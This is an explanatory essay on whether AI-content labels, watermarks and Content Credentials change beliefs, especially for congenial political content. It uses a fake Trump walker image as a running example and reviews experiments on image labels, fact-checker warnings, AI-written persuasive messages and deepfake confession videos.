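# Do AI-content labels and watermarks change beliefs when content confirms what people already think?

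## What labels and watermarks tell a viewer

An AI label is a visible notice that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter a piece of content. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all display such labels, and several governments now require disclosure. The less visible tools behind the labels are watermarks hidden in the content, signed records attached to the file, and software that estimates whether a picture is synthetic. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawmakers expect labels to help people recognise AI-made misinformation, but that a label does not indicate whether the content is true.

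A fake image from December 2025 illustrates the difference. On 11 December, Keith Edwards, a Democratic political strategist, posted an image on X of President Donald Trump using a walker. The caption presented it as a leak from moments after Trump signed an executive order on AI regulation. The image drew millions of views, according to WCVB's *Real or deepfake?* (2025). Snopes' *Don't fall for photo showing Trump using walker* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini assistant found Google's invisible watermark in the image, and that two independent detection services rated it as very probably AI-made.

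Suppose X had printed "AI-generated" under the picture, and a Republican who thinks Trump is in good health and a Democrat who thinks he is failing both saw the label. This pairing is realistic, since 79% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans called Trump's health fair or poor in a YouGov (2025) poll on 12–15 December. The national figures were much the same in early September, before the picture existed. The Republican, who already doubted the picture, would still think Trump is in good health. The Democrat would accept that the picture is fake but still think Trump is failing.

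### From the file to the label

A platform may receive a signal that AI was involved, either from something in the file or from the uploader's declaration. The platform then decides whether to show the viewer a label.

A watermark is a signal built into the content itself. The walker picture carries Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. After a generator produces an image, a neural network called an encoder alters the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, can later check an image for the pattern and recover a short string of data that helps trace its origin. The pattern has to survive the changes that images commonly undergo online, so the team tested a version of the system on 30 of them, including changes to colour, quality and geometry. The decoder still found the watermark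 in 99.98% of watermarked images, at a setting meant to wrongly flag about one unmarked image in a thousand.

Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than those accidents. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), cites methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little visible damage. It also warns of forgery, in which an attacker adds a watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic.

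A positive result is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that a particular company's AI tool was used on the image, but it is less clear about what the tool did. When Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, checked the walker picture with Gemini, the result was that "most or all of the content was edited or generated with Google AI", which could describe either an altered photograph or a fully generated image. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) examines a picture of the British home secretary that carried a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools. Someone had used AI to add a green coat and the headscarf to a real photograph. The watermark could show that AI had been used, but the original photograph was needed to identify the changes. A negative result is even less informative, because many generators add no watermark.

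Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA, the record contains statements about when and where the file originated, what tools changed it, and whether AI was used. The software or device that writes the record signs it cryptographically, so later tampering invalidates the signature. Both cameras and image generators can do this, which makes Content Credentials useful for authenticating real photographs too. But the record is stored alongside the image rather than in its pixels, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and some platforms remove it on upload. C2PA (2025) also acknowledges that the history may have gaps, because people can modify a file without updating the record.

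The signature guarantees who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but the signer may have entered false information. Young and colleagues note that this can happen when someone adds credentials to an old file. A viewer therefore has to judge how far to trust the signer.

When a file carries no mark or record, a platform can use a detector, a program that looks for statistical traces of AI generation and estimates whether the content is AI-generated. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors are around 95% accurate, provided that the detector knows the generator and nobody is trying to fool it. They cite much worse results for off-the-shelf tools on hard test sets, and attacks that cut the share of deepfakes some detectors catch to below 30%. Partial edits of the Mahmood kind are harder to detect than wholly synthetic images. Young and colleagues also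 say that as a detector improves, people more readily believe it when it is wrong.

The remaining signal is the uploader's disclosure. YouTube and TikTok require creators to disclose realistic AI-made content, and Meta requires the same for realistic AI-made video and audio. This works well for people who don't want to deceive, but anyone who wants a fake to pass as real has good reason not to disclose it.

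Platforms differ in what they do with these signals. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed the rules as of March 2025. Meta added an "AI Info" label when a file's metadata pointed to AI, and TikTok used Content Credentials to apply its "AI-generated" label automatically. YouTube put its notice in the expanded description, where few people look, but placed it over the video for sensitive subjects such as elections. X had no uniform AI label and relied on Community Notes, its system for user-written annotations. A file can therefore carry a signal that no viewer sees. The walker picture had a watermark from the start, but people learned of it only when they gave the picture to Gemini and asked.

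Even when labels and watermarks work as intended, the viewer learns only that AI made or changed the picture. The viewer still can't tell whether the accompanying claim is true, because a genuine photograph with valid credentials can have a false caption, and a publisher can illustrate a true story with a synthetic image.

### Process labels and harm labels

"AI-generated" is a process label, which describes how someone made the content. A harm label warns that content may mislead or is false. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) built their experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* on this distinction. They showed Americans real social media posts with images that fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Some labels said the image was "generated using artificial intelligence", others warned that it "could mislead people", and some combined the two.

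Platforms can use software to apply process labels to millions of files, based on the signals above. A harm label requires a judgement about the claim, usually by a human fact-checker, and people will dispute that judgement.

Participants in the experiments said that every label, including the plain "AI-generated" one, helped them at least somewhat to understand whether the content was true or false. The plain label describes only how the content was made, so any conclusion about its truth is the viewer's own inference. That inference is often sensible, since a fabricated photograph of an event is poor evidence that the event took place, but a viewer who likes the content may not make it. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz add in *There are lots of ways to label AI content* that a label may come from the creator or from somebody else afterwards, and the viewer may be unable to tell which.

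### Four outcomes

"Does the label work?" has at least four meanings, and experiments differ in which they test.

| Outcome | What it measures | In the walker case |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity belief | Whether the viewer thinks the content is what it appears to be | Did a camera record this scene? |
| Claim belief | Whether the viewer thinks the content's assertion is true | Did Trump use a walker that day? |
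| Attitude | Support for or opposition to a person or policy | Do I approve of Trump? |
| Willingness to share or engage | Whether the viewer would repost, like or comment | Will I pass this on? |

A process label is directly relevant only to authenticity belief. It can affect the other outcomes only through the viewer's own reasoning, which may stop at any step. The Democrat in the example now knows that no camera recorded the scene. If the picture was the viewer's only reason to think that Trump used a walker that day, belief in that narrow claim should fall. But this viewer had other reasons to believe the broader claim that he is in poor health, and the stronger those reasons were, the less losing the picture should weaken that belief. Researchers may therefore find a larger effect when they ask about the narrow claim than when they ask about the broad one, even with the same label and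 the same people.

A label bears even less directly on attitude, because someone can give up a belief about Trump's health and dislike him as much as before. Sharing may hardly depend on belief. Snopes found users who seemed to take Edwards's post as a joke, and a second popular fake, in which the walker was gold, had Gemini's visible mark in the corner. Someone who reposts a picture because it is funny still has that reason after learning that it is synthetic.

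### Priors and motivated reasoning

A person's prior is what they believed about a claim before seeing the content. Content is congenial when it supports something the viewer already believes or someone they already favour, and uncongenial when it does the opposite. The walker picture was congenial to the Democrat and uncongenial to the Republican.

Psychologists have long suspected that people treat content that confirms their beliefs differently from content that contradicts them. Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they want to feel that they could justify the belief to a neutral observer. So they search their memory, and choose among ways of weighing evidence, until the conclusion they want looks reasonable. *Motivated Skepticism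 in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) tested the idea with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even when asked to be even-handed. They spent longer on opposing arguments and used the time to find fault with them.

A label on content that confirms a viewer's beliefs is unwelcome evidence, and Kunda's account suggests two ways to respond to it that seem reasonable. The Democrat could dispute the label because detectors do make mistakes, in which case an experiment would find no change in authenticity belief. Or the Democrat could accept the label but keep believing the claim, thinking, "The picture is fake, but everyone knows he is unwell." Authenticity belief could then fall while claim belief stayed the same.

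If a label doesn't change someone's belief in a claim, that does not prove motivated reasoning. Someone with good independent evidence for a claim should keep believing it after one piece of evidence is discredited, whether or not the claim is pleasant. To separate the two explanations, researchers need people whose beliefs conflict with their wishes. The 12% of Republicans who rated Trump's health as fair or poor may be such a group, because the picture fits what they think and most of them probably wish it did not. Studies that sort participants only by party group them with other Republicans.

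### How to read the results

Experiments on labels usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average, so that researchers can compare surveys that use different scales. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD. If answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that would be a drop of about a sixth of a point. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the label would believe the claim more than about 44% of the people who did not see it. Psychologists' usual rule of thumb is that 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

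The 95% confidence interval for each estimate is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. For belief, it ran from −0.24 to −0.03, which excludes zero. The same label changed willingness to share by an estimated −0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.08, so the experiment could not distinguish this effect from zero. In the second experiment, with all the labels pooled, the image's credibility fell by 0.34 SD, belief in the claim by 0.25 SD and willingness to share by 0.11 SD. One would expect this order if labels have less effect on responses that are less directly about the image.

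An average can hide a split. A drop of 0.14 SD might mean that everybody moved a little, or that half the sample fell by 0.23 and the other half by 0.05. Statisticians call a difference of this kind an interaction: the effect of the label depends on who is looking at it. With congenial and uncongenial content, the calculation is

interaction = (label effect on congenial content) − (label effect on uncongenial content).

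If the invented figures above were −0.05 SD for congenial content and −0.23 SD for uncongenial content, the interaction would be +0.18 SD. The label would then have less effect when the content confirmed what people already thought.

Interactions are hard to measure because, with two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the interaction is about twice the margin on the average effect. In the example, the margin on the average effect was roughly 0.1 SD either way, so the margin on the interaction would be about 0.2 SD, and a study could easily miss a real gap of 0.18 SD. A study that finds "no significant interaction" may have been too small to detect one. To show that a label affects two groups differently, researchers have to test the difference itself, even if the effect is significant in one group and insignificant in the other.

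A floor effect could also distort the comparison between parties. Republicans who already gave the walker picture the lowest possible rating could not rate it any lower after seeing a label. The label would then seem to work better on Democrats, whose views the picture suited, merely because their ratings started higher and had more room to drop.

The question is whether learning that content is AI-made changes what people believe about the world as well as about the content itself, and whether beliefs change least among people who already agreed with its message.

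## The case that labels reduce belief across the public

People who favour AI labels argue that someone scrolling past a realistic picture often can't tell whether it came from a camera or an image generator, while the platform may have a watermark reading that points to the answer. A label shares this information and leaves the post up, so viewers still decide what to believe and share. Wittenberg and colleagues describe the appeal similarly, saying labels could inform people without taking away their control over what they see.

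Supporters of labels don't usually claim large effects. Cameron Martel, an MIT researcher who studies fact-checkers' warnings, said in *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) that labels "aren't perfect" and that platforms also need stronger measures for more harmful content, but that warnings can help a broad range of people. Modest effects can still matter when many people are exposed. Short explanations that people read before they see false content lower its credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 SD, which Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, consider substantial across hundreds of millions of users. Experiments on AI labels have found effects of roughly that size, so the same argument applies to labels if people see them.

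On this view a label succeeds if it lowers the average viewer's belief in a false claim, even if many viewers don't budge.

### Two experiments with real fakes

The most direct evidence comes from the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and 4,356 in December. Participants came from an online panel, with quotas to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

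Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI image that had already circulated online. The researchers chose the post at random from 14 in October and 29 in December. One post claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while under arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The researchers reworded some captions so that every post made a claim clear enough to ask about.

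A control group saw its posts without a label. Everyone else saw a small banner under the image. In October the banner carried one of four labels, modelled on those that platforms and policymakers were already using:

- "AI-Generated", for media "generated using artificial intelligence"
- "Artificial", for content that someone had "edited or digitally altered"
- "Manipulated", for media that someone had "altered, manipulated, or fabricated"
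- "False", with a note that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media.

In December the researchers built the labels from parts so they could separate the effect of each part. A label could mention AI, mention editing in general, or give no information about how the image was made. It could also include a warning that the image "could mislead people". The combinations produced five labels, plus the unlabelled control.

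Participants first said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did unrelated tasks. In October they answered questions about their emotions and solved logic problems, and in December they answered 19 questions about their personal values. The researchers then asked whether the event in the post had really happened. This gap makes the result more convincing, because someone who answers immediately may simply repeat the banner's wording. But the gap was short, and the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

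With all the labels pooled, belief in the claim was 0.21 SD lower than in the control group in October (95% CI −0.29 to −0.12) and 0.25 SD lower in December (95% CI −0.33 to −0.17). The December experiment reproduced the October result with new participants and about twice as many posts.

### AI wording and harm wording

The pooled figures combine labels that differ a good deal in what they tell the viewer.

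| Experiment | Label | Change in claim belief (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| October | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| October | "False" | −0.23 |
| October | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| December | Generated using AI | about −0.23 |
| December | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| December | Could mislead people, edited or altered | −0.28 |
| December | Could mislead people, generated using AI | −0.34 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from other numbers in the paper. In December, mentioning AI lowered belief by an average of 0.18 SD across labels with and without the warning that the image could mislead. The estimated effect was 0.10 SD weaker with the warning. Adding half of that difference to the average gives a drop of about 0.23 SD for mentioning AI without the warning. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.21 SD for the warning without any mention of AI.

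The plain AI label did about as well as the plain harm label in December. In October, "AI-Generated" did worse than "Manipulated" by 0.13 SD, but the gap between it and "False" was small enough to be due to chance. Harm wording may work somewhat better than AI wording when a label contains only one of them, but these experiments don't establish that.

Combining the two reduced belief the most, by 0.34 SD. If answers had the standard deviation of 1.2 points used in the earlier example, that would be a drop of about two-fifths of a point on the five-point scale. The average person who saw the combined label would believe the claim more strongly than about 37% of the people who saw no label. The combined effect was, if anything, slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because many people who read that an image is AI-made already conclude that it could mislead them.

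Participants' opinions of the labels fit that explanation. In December they rated the plain AI label 0.21 SD more helpful for judging whether the content was true than the label that only warned it could mislead. The AI label doesn't mention truth, but it gives the viewer a reason for doubt, which "could mislead people" doesn't. The October participants had rated "AI-Generated" as less helpful than the other three labels on the same question, so the preference may depend on the alternatives.

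Sharing followed a different pattern. The "AI-Generated" label had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share in October, and the December estimate of −0.07 SD was also indistinguishable from zero. The other three October labels reduced willingness to share. Participants answered the sharing question straight after seeing the post, so they can't have forgotten the label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how social media feeds could credit AI's role in content, concludes that harm labels and combined labels are better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

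Whether this counts against AI labels depends on their purpose. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a platform might want people to know how an image was made without discouraging them from engaging with it, since most AI images aren't meant to deceive. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake needs more than a label saying how it was made. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should also reflect whether a technical change matters to the audience. Such labels would be more useful but, unlike automatic process labels, would require someone to judge which changes matter.

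### How far the result extends

Some participants said in their comments that they had missed the banner at first. The averages include these people, so the label probably had a larger effect on those who read it. But participants saw a single post in a survey and had already passed two attention checks. People scrolling through a busy feed would presumably miss the label more often.

The date matters as well, because many Americans had little experience of AI images in 2023, and a label may have told them something they would not have considered. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium, has since combined 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-made misinformation and ways to counter it. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, which summarises the analysis, people have become more sceptical of visual misinformation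 over time. If viewers already doubt a picture, a label can't reduce their belief in it as much.

The same meta-analysis found that labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-made misinformation on average, but the size of the reduction varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, attribute the variation to design, wording, timing and source. They say a badly designed label may do nothing or even backfire, but they want platforms to test and improve labels rather than abandon them.

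Two of the five researchers on the Wittenberg paper had previously received research funding from Google, and one of them had also received funding from Meta. Wittenberg joined Meta after the research was done. Both companies have an interest in labels, so it helps that a German experiment, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found much the same thing. In it, 877 people looked at twelve Instagram-style posts, half of which contained AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" labels and another saw "Misleading" labels. Both kinds of label lowered belief that the events in the AI images had occurred, by about 0.27 SD. This suggests that a plain AI label can reduce belief in an event as much as one that warns the content is misleading.

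### A conflicting result on political images

*It Works When It Works* reports two further online experiments, which used only political images and found no such effect on belief. Participants who saw the labels thought that humans had been less involved in making the image, whether or not it was AI-made. But the labels had no effect on how truthful participants thought the images were, or on their stated willingness to engage with them.

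In the second of these experiments, seeing labelled AI images made later, unlabelled ones seem more authentic, which is called the implied authenticity effect. It also made people more suspicious in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Researchers agree that people understand the label, but disagree about whether people infer from "AI made this picture" that the event it shows didn't happen. Wittenberg and colleagues found that many viewers draw that conclusion, while *It Works When It Works* found no sign that they do.

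The choice of images could explain part of the conflict. Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that fact-checkers had already found misleading, and paired each with a definite claim about an event. If an image is the main evidence that Biden became a Buddhist, learning that it is synthetic removes most of the reason to believe the claim. The political experiments also labeled images that weren't AI-made. An AI label on an ordinary picture of a politician giving a speech may make viewers doubt the picture without giving them much reason to doubt that the speech took place. But a mixed set of images can't be the whole explanation, because the German experiment used one too and still found a drop.

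A likelier explanation is the difference between narrow and broad claims. The American and German experiments that found an effect both asked whether a particular event had happened. A question about how truthful a political image is can be broader. A viewer might call an invented picture of a politician surrounded by angry voters truthful because the politician really is unpopular.

The effect of a label may also depend on whether the post is about politics. The posts in the Wittenberg experiments included religious leaders and celebrities as well as politicians. People usually have more background beliefs about politicians, so discounting one picture may change their views less.

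Finally, experiments can easily miss small effects. With one answer per person, an experiment needs about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.14 SD, the smallest that Wittenberg and colleagues found. It needs only about 215 per group for the same chance of detecting a drop of 0.27 SD, the size of the German result. A finding of no effect is therefore much stronger evidence against the larger drop than against the smaller one.

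None of these explanations has been tested directly. An experiment could test them by showing all participants the same labeled political images, then asking half whether the specific event happened and the other half whether the image is generally truthful. For now, the evidence that labels reduce belief is stronger for claims that a particular event occurred than for political messages in general.

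### Warnings that people distrust

A label might lower average belief by persuading only people who already trust whoever applied it. The best evidence against this possibility comes from research on fact-checkers' warnings. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments involving 14,133 Americans. David Rand also worked on the Wittenberg experiments, so the two sets of evidence aren't fully independent.

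Martel and Rand first developed an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers and tried it on 1,000 people. One question was how often professional fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reports that people further to the political right were more distrustful. Republicans who knew more about the news and did better on tests of analytic thinking were especially distrustful compared with Democrats, so ignorance doesn't explain the distrust well.

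In the experiments, participants saw 12 to 36 news posts, some true and some false. In ten experiments they rated how accurate the posts were, and in eleven they said whether they would share them. Some participants saw warnings on most of the false posts, and the others saw no warnings.

The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, relative to the group without warnings. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. If average belief without warnings were 40 on a 100-point scale, the warnings would lower it to about 29 overall and to about 35 among the most distrustful. The effect on belief was less than half as large in the most distrustful group, but the warnings still reduced belief and did not backfire.

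Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might respond to warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. They may see that a particular headline is false and still distrust fact-checkers in general. Some may trust fact-checkers' skills but object to their choice of what to check. Republicans may express distrust partly out of party loyalty, without believing that fact-checks are unreliable. People considering whether to share the post may worry about their reputation. Or the warning may prompt people to look harder at the headline and notice its flaws.

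An AI label might make someone look at the content again, as any banner might. Complaints about selective checking might be weaker for AI labels, because a platform can automatically label every watermarked file. But these are guesses based on experiments that did not test AI labels.

### Why a "false" warning is a different treatment

A fact-checker who marks a headline false has already answered the question that researchers then ask participants. Participants who trust the fact-checker even slightly should lower their rating. With an AI label, they must work out what the image's origin implies about the claim. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction, that a label about the source puts an item in a category but doesn't supply evidence about the item itself. That claim is too strong for a picture offered as proof of an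 event, since a synthetic picture can't be a record of it, but it seems about right for an illustration beside a news story.

Fact-checkers can also use evidence from outside the image. In the walker case, they could look for video of Trump leaving the signing ceremony, and a "false" verdict based on that video would count against the claim itself. The Democrat who accepted the AI label could still believe the claim, but accepting the "false" verdict would mean giving it up.

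Fact-checkers are supposed to put warnings only on false or misleading posts, while an AI label can also appear on true ones. The inference that leads people to doubt a labeled fake may then lower their belief in a labeled post that is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns of this effect, and Lin and Zhang found it with written science posts.

Still, the October experiment found no reliable difference between the effects of "False" and "AI-Generated" labels. When an image shows an invented event, many viewers seem to infer from the "AI-Generated" label alone that the event didn't happen. Martel and Rand's finding about distrustful people may not transfer to AI labels, because they measured distrust of human fact-checkers, and people might distrust a platform's detection software for different reasons.

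### What an average hides about congenial content

Wittenberg and colleagues checked whether the labels' effects varied by characteristics including age, digital literacy and party, and report that the differences between groups were generally small and inconsistent. But their political posts included about as many images of Democrats as of Republicans, so comparing Democratic and Republican participants can't show whether the labels work just as well when the content suits people's views.

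Suppose a label lowers belief by 0.35 SD for uncongenial posts and by only 0.07 SD for congenial ones, among both Democrats and Republicans. If each party sees equal numbers of congenial and uncongenial posts, the average drop will be 0.21 SD in both. Researchers comparing the parties would find no difference, although the label was five times as effective on uncongenial posts. To detect that gap, they would need to record which side each post favours and test the interaction between the label and political fit.

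The fact-checking experiments have the same limitation, because they mixed headlines favouring Democrats with ones favouring Republicans. A Republican who distrusts fact-checkers may still readily accept a warning on a story that flatters Democrats. Such responses would raise the average effect among distrustful people, even if warnings on stories that flatter Republicans had no effect.

Another complication is that, for ethical reasons, Wittenberg and colleagues left out images they thought might be especially persuasive or harmful, including those that made serious allegations of personal misconduct. Such allegations are among the things partisans might most like to believe about an opponent. Some of the posts in the study also made claims that few people had any prior reason to accept. Hardly anyone thought Biden was a Buddhist before seeing the picture, so viewers who learned it was fake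 had little other reason to believe the claim, unlike many of the Democrats who saw the walker picture.

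## The case that labelled content still persuades

The posts in the Wittenberg experiments used pictures as proof that something had happened, and labelling a picture as AI-generated removes that proof. Much persuasive content relies on arguments instead. Suppose a language model writes an essay arguing that presidents should publish their medical records. A reader who finds out that AI wrote it has learned nothing about whether presidents should do so.

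People who doubt that labels protect the public can cite experiments on arguments and on fake recordings. Labelled content still changed minds in both, but probably for different reasons.

The strength of an argument depends on whether its premises are true and support the conclusion, whoever wrote it, so a reader who finds a labelled essay convincing has not necessarily made a mistake. The label carries some information, because readers take many of an essay's facts on trust and language models sometimes make facts up. But people make facts up too, and a reader who never knew who wrote the essay has only a weak reason to trust it less after seeing the label.

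Footage of an official admitting to a bribe is evidence because a camera recorded him saying it. Footage generated by software has no connection to anything he did. Viewers who know it was generated should therefore return to what they believed before watching, but in experiments many do so only partly.

A clearer label won't make a sound argument less persuasive if readers already understand that AI wrote it. It might still help with a fake recording, because viewers who stay persuaded despite the label seem to be making an error.

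### Arguments under an AI label

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment on arguments. The researchers surveyed 1,601 Americans, each about one of four policy questions: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms. They chose topics on which few people hold firm views, because a label can only reduce persuasion if the message would otherwise persuade people.

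According to a preprint with the same title (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message for each policy in June 2024, using evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers corrected any factual errors by hand. One of the titles in the team's policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (Stanford HAI, 2025), is "College athletes should be paid salaries."

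Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. Everyone assigned to the same policy read the same text. The researchers told one group that it was written by "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and another that it was written by a human policy expert with the same training. They didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

The messages moved participants' views by an average of 9.74 points. Most participants also believed the labels. 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed that AI wrote the message, and 89.3% of people who saw the human label believed that a person did, for a combined 92.0%. The preprint gives 94.6% for both labels, but that figure is for the AI label alone.

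The AI label made no detectable difference to how persuasive the message was. People's views shifted an estimated 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, and the results were similar across political parties.

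The study could have missed a small effect of the AI label, but not a large one. At the end of the interval most favourable to labels, the label would have reduced a shift of nearly ten points by 1.73 points, less than a fifth.

The label's effect may understate the effect of believing that AI wrote the message, because 31% of people who saw no label already believed this. The label raised that share by about 64 percentage points. If the label works only by changing that belief, the belief could reduce the shift by up to 1.73 ÷ 0.64, or about 2.7 points, leaving more than two-thirds of the shift in place.

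A message labelled as human-written may be slightly more persuasive than one labelled as AI-written. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label they saw, the message was 1.82 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, though the interval only just included zero. Older participants also moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. But Gallegos and colleagues argue that comparing the AI label with no label better predicts what a labelling law would do, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled.

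The word "expert" complicates that comparison. People who saw the AI label were told that the message's author was an AI and an expert, while people who saw no label were told neither. Respect for expertise might therefore have fully offset any influence the message lost through distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues chose the word because AI companies describe their models in similar terms, but they acknowledge that the result may not apply to a more sceptical label or to a plainer one, the kind platforms mostly use.

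The 9.74-point shift may overstate how much the messages persuaded people. Every participant read a message, so no group answered the question twice without reading one. Some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed that the researchers expected them to. This should affect all the groups alike, so it wouldn't bias the comparison between labels, but it would leave less real persuasion for a label to reduce.

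### Lower accuracy ratings, unchanged support

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label without the word "expert". Their sample of 3,861 British adults was also better than those in most label experiments, which recruit volunteers from online panels, because it came from a panel that recruits people through randomly selected postal addresses.

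In mid-2024 the participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. The page looked like a BBC News story. Some read a version that promoted the policy, and others read one that gave both sides. For about half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

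People who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Their interest in learning more about basic income was 0.096 points lower on a four-point scale. Their support for the policy was 0.022 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Readers trusted the article a little less but supported the policy about as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy like this reflects long-standing political views, which a single article is unlikely to change. Interest is more of an immediate reaction, so it may depend more on who seems to have written the piece.

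If that explanation is right, the study is weaker evidence about persuasion than it first appears. An article that changes nobody's mind will leave support at the same level with or without a label. Everyone in the experiment read an article, so we can't tell how much the article itself changed support. The American experiment is stronger on this point because it measured people's views before and after they read the message, and those views changed.

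The study may also have been unable to detect an effect of the expected size. The reported figures imply an interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.06 for the change in support. If support fell by half as much as perceived accuracy did, the drop would be about 0.08, within that range. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on support, but not a small one resulting from the small loss of trust.

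The two experiments' results differ on accuracy, where Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect. The description of the AI as an expert, people's experience with AI, or both could explain the difference. Participants on Prolific, the survey platform used for the American experiment, are relatively familiar with AI text. In Britain, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure.

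The British experiment provides some direct evidence that familiarity matters. Before the article, half the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points in this group, compared with about 0.24 in the other. They had expected the explanation to make people more suspicious of the label, but think it may have made AI writing seem more normal. If a few sentences can do that, the loss of trust that researchers measured in 2024 may shrink as people get used to AI.

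### Which arguments a label can weaken

Other evidence is less clear. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants.

According to the smoking-campaign paper, AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. The meta-analysis covers newscasts and live chats as well as written messages, so it supports the general idea that AI can persuade people but doesn't isolate the effect of a label.

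*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive. Strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

The author may matter more than usual when the subject is health, because readers have more reason to care who wrote an argument the more it depends on facts they have to take on trust. Few readers can check a statement about a drug's side effects, but they can judge for themselves whether it is fair for colleges to profit from unpaid athletes.

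Style could matter for the same reason. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages were deliberately factual and logical, and that labels might do more damage to personal appeals. One such appeal might be a mother's first-person account of being unable to afford her son's insulin. If AI invented the mother, the story is no longer testimony, and readers learn this from the label. Although it is text, such a story is closer to a fake recording than to an argument about drug prices.

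### A confession that viewers knew was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how a video of a fake confession affects people who have been warned that it is fake. They made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before, and ran three experiments, two with Americans (175 and 275 people) and one with 223 people in Britain.

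In the first two experiments, participants read a brief introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. They then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, of him in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor giving the confession and used software to replace his face with another man's.

They also needed to know how guilty Carter would seem to someone who hadn't heard the confession, so they made a control clip from the original footage, with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Earlier studies had compared viewers who were warned about a deepfake with viewers who weren't. That comparison can show that a warning helps, but not whether the video still has some influence.

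Some participants saw a specific warning before the deepfake that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The second experiment added a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Both warnings came with a short explanation of the term "deepfake".

Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 for "definitely not" to +3 for "definitely yes". The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. They also rated whether the video was a deepfake and explained both answers in their own words. The researchers used these explanations to count the people who judged Carter guilty because of what they saw in the video.

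The third experiment used newer AI software to generate a video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. This experiment had no control clip, so the researchers compared the flagged deepfake with videos that carried no warning.

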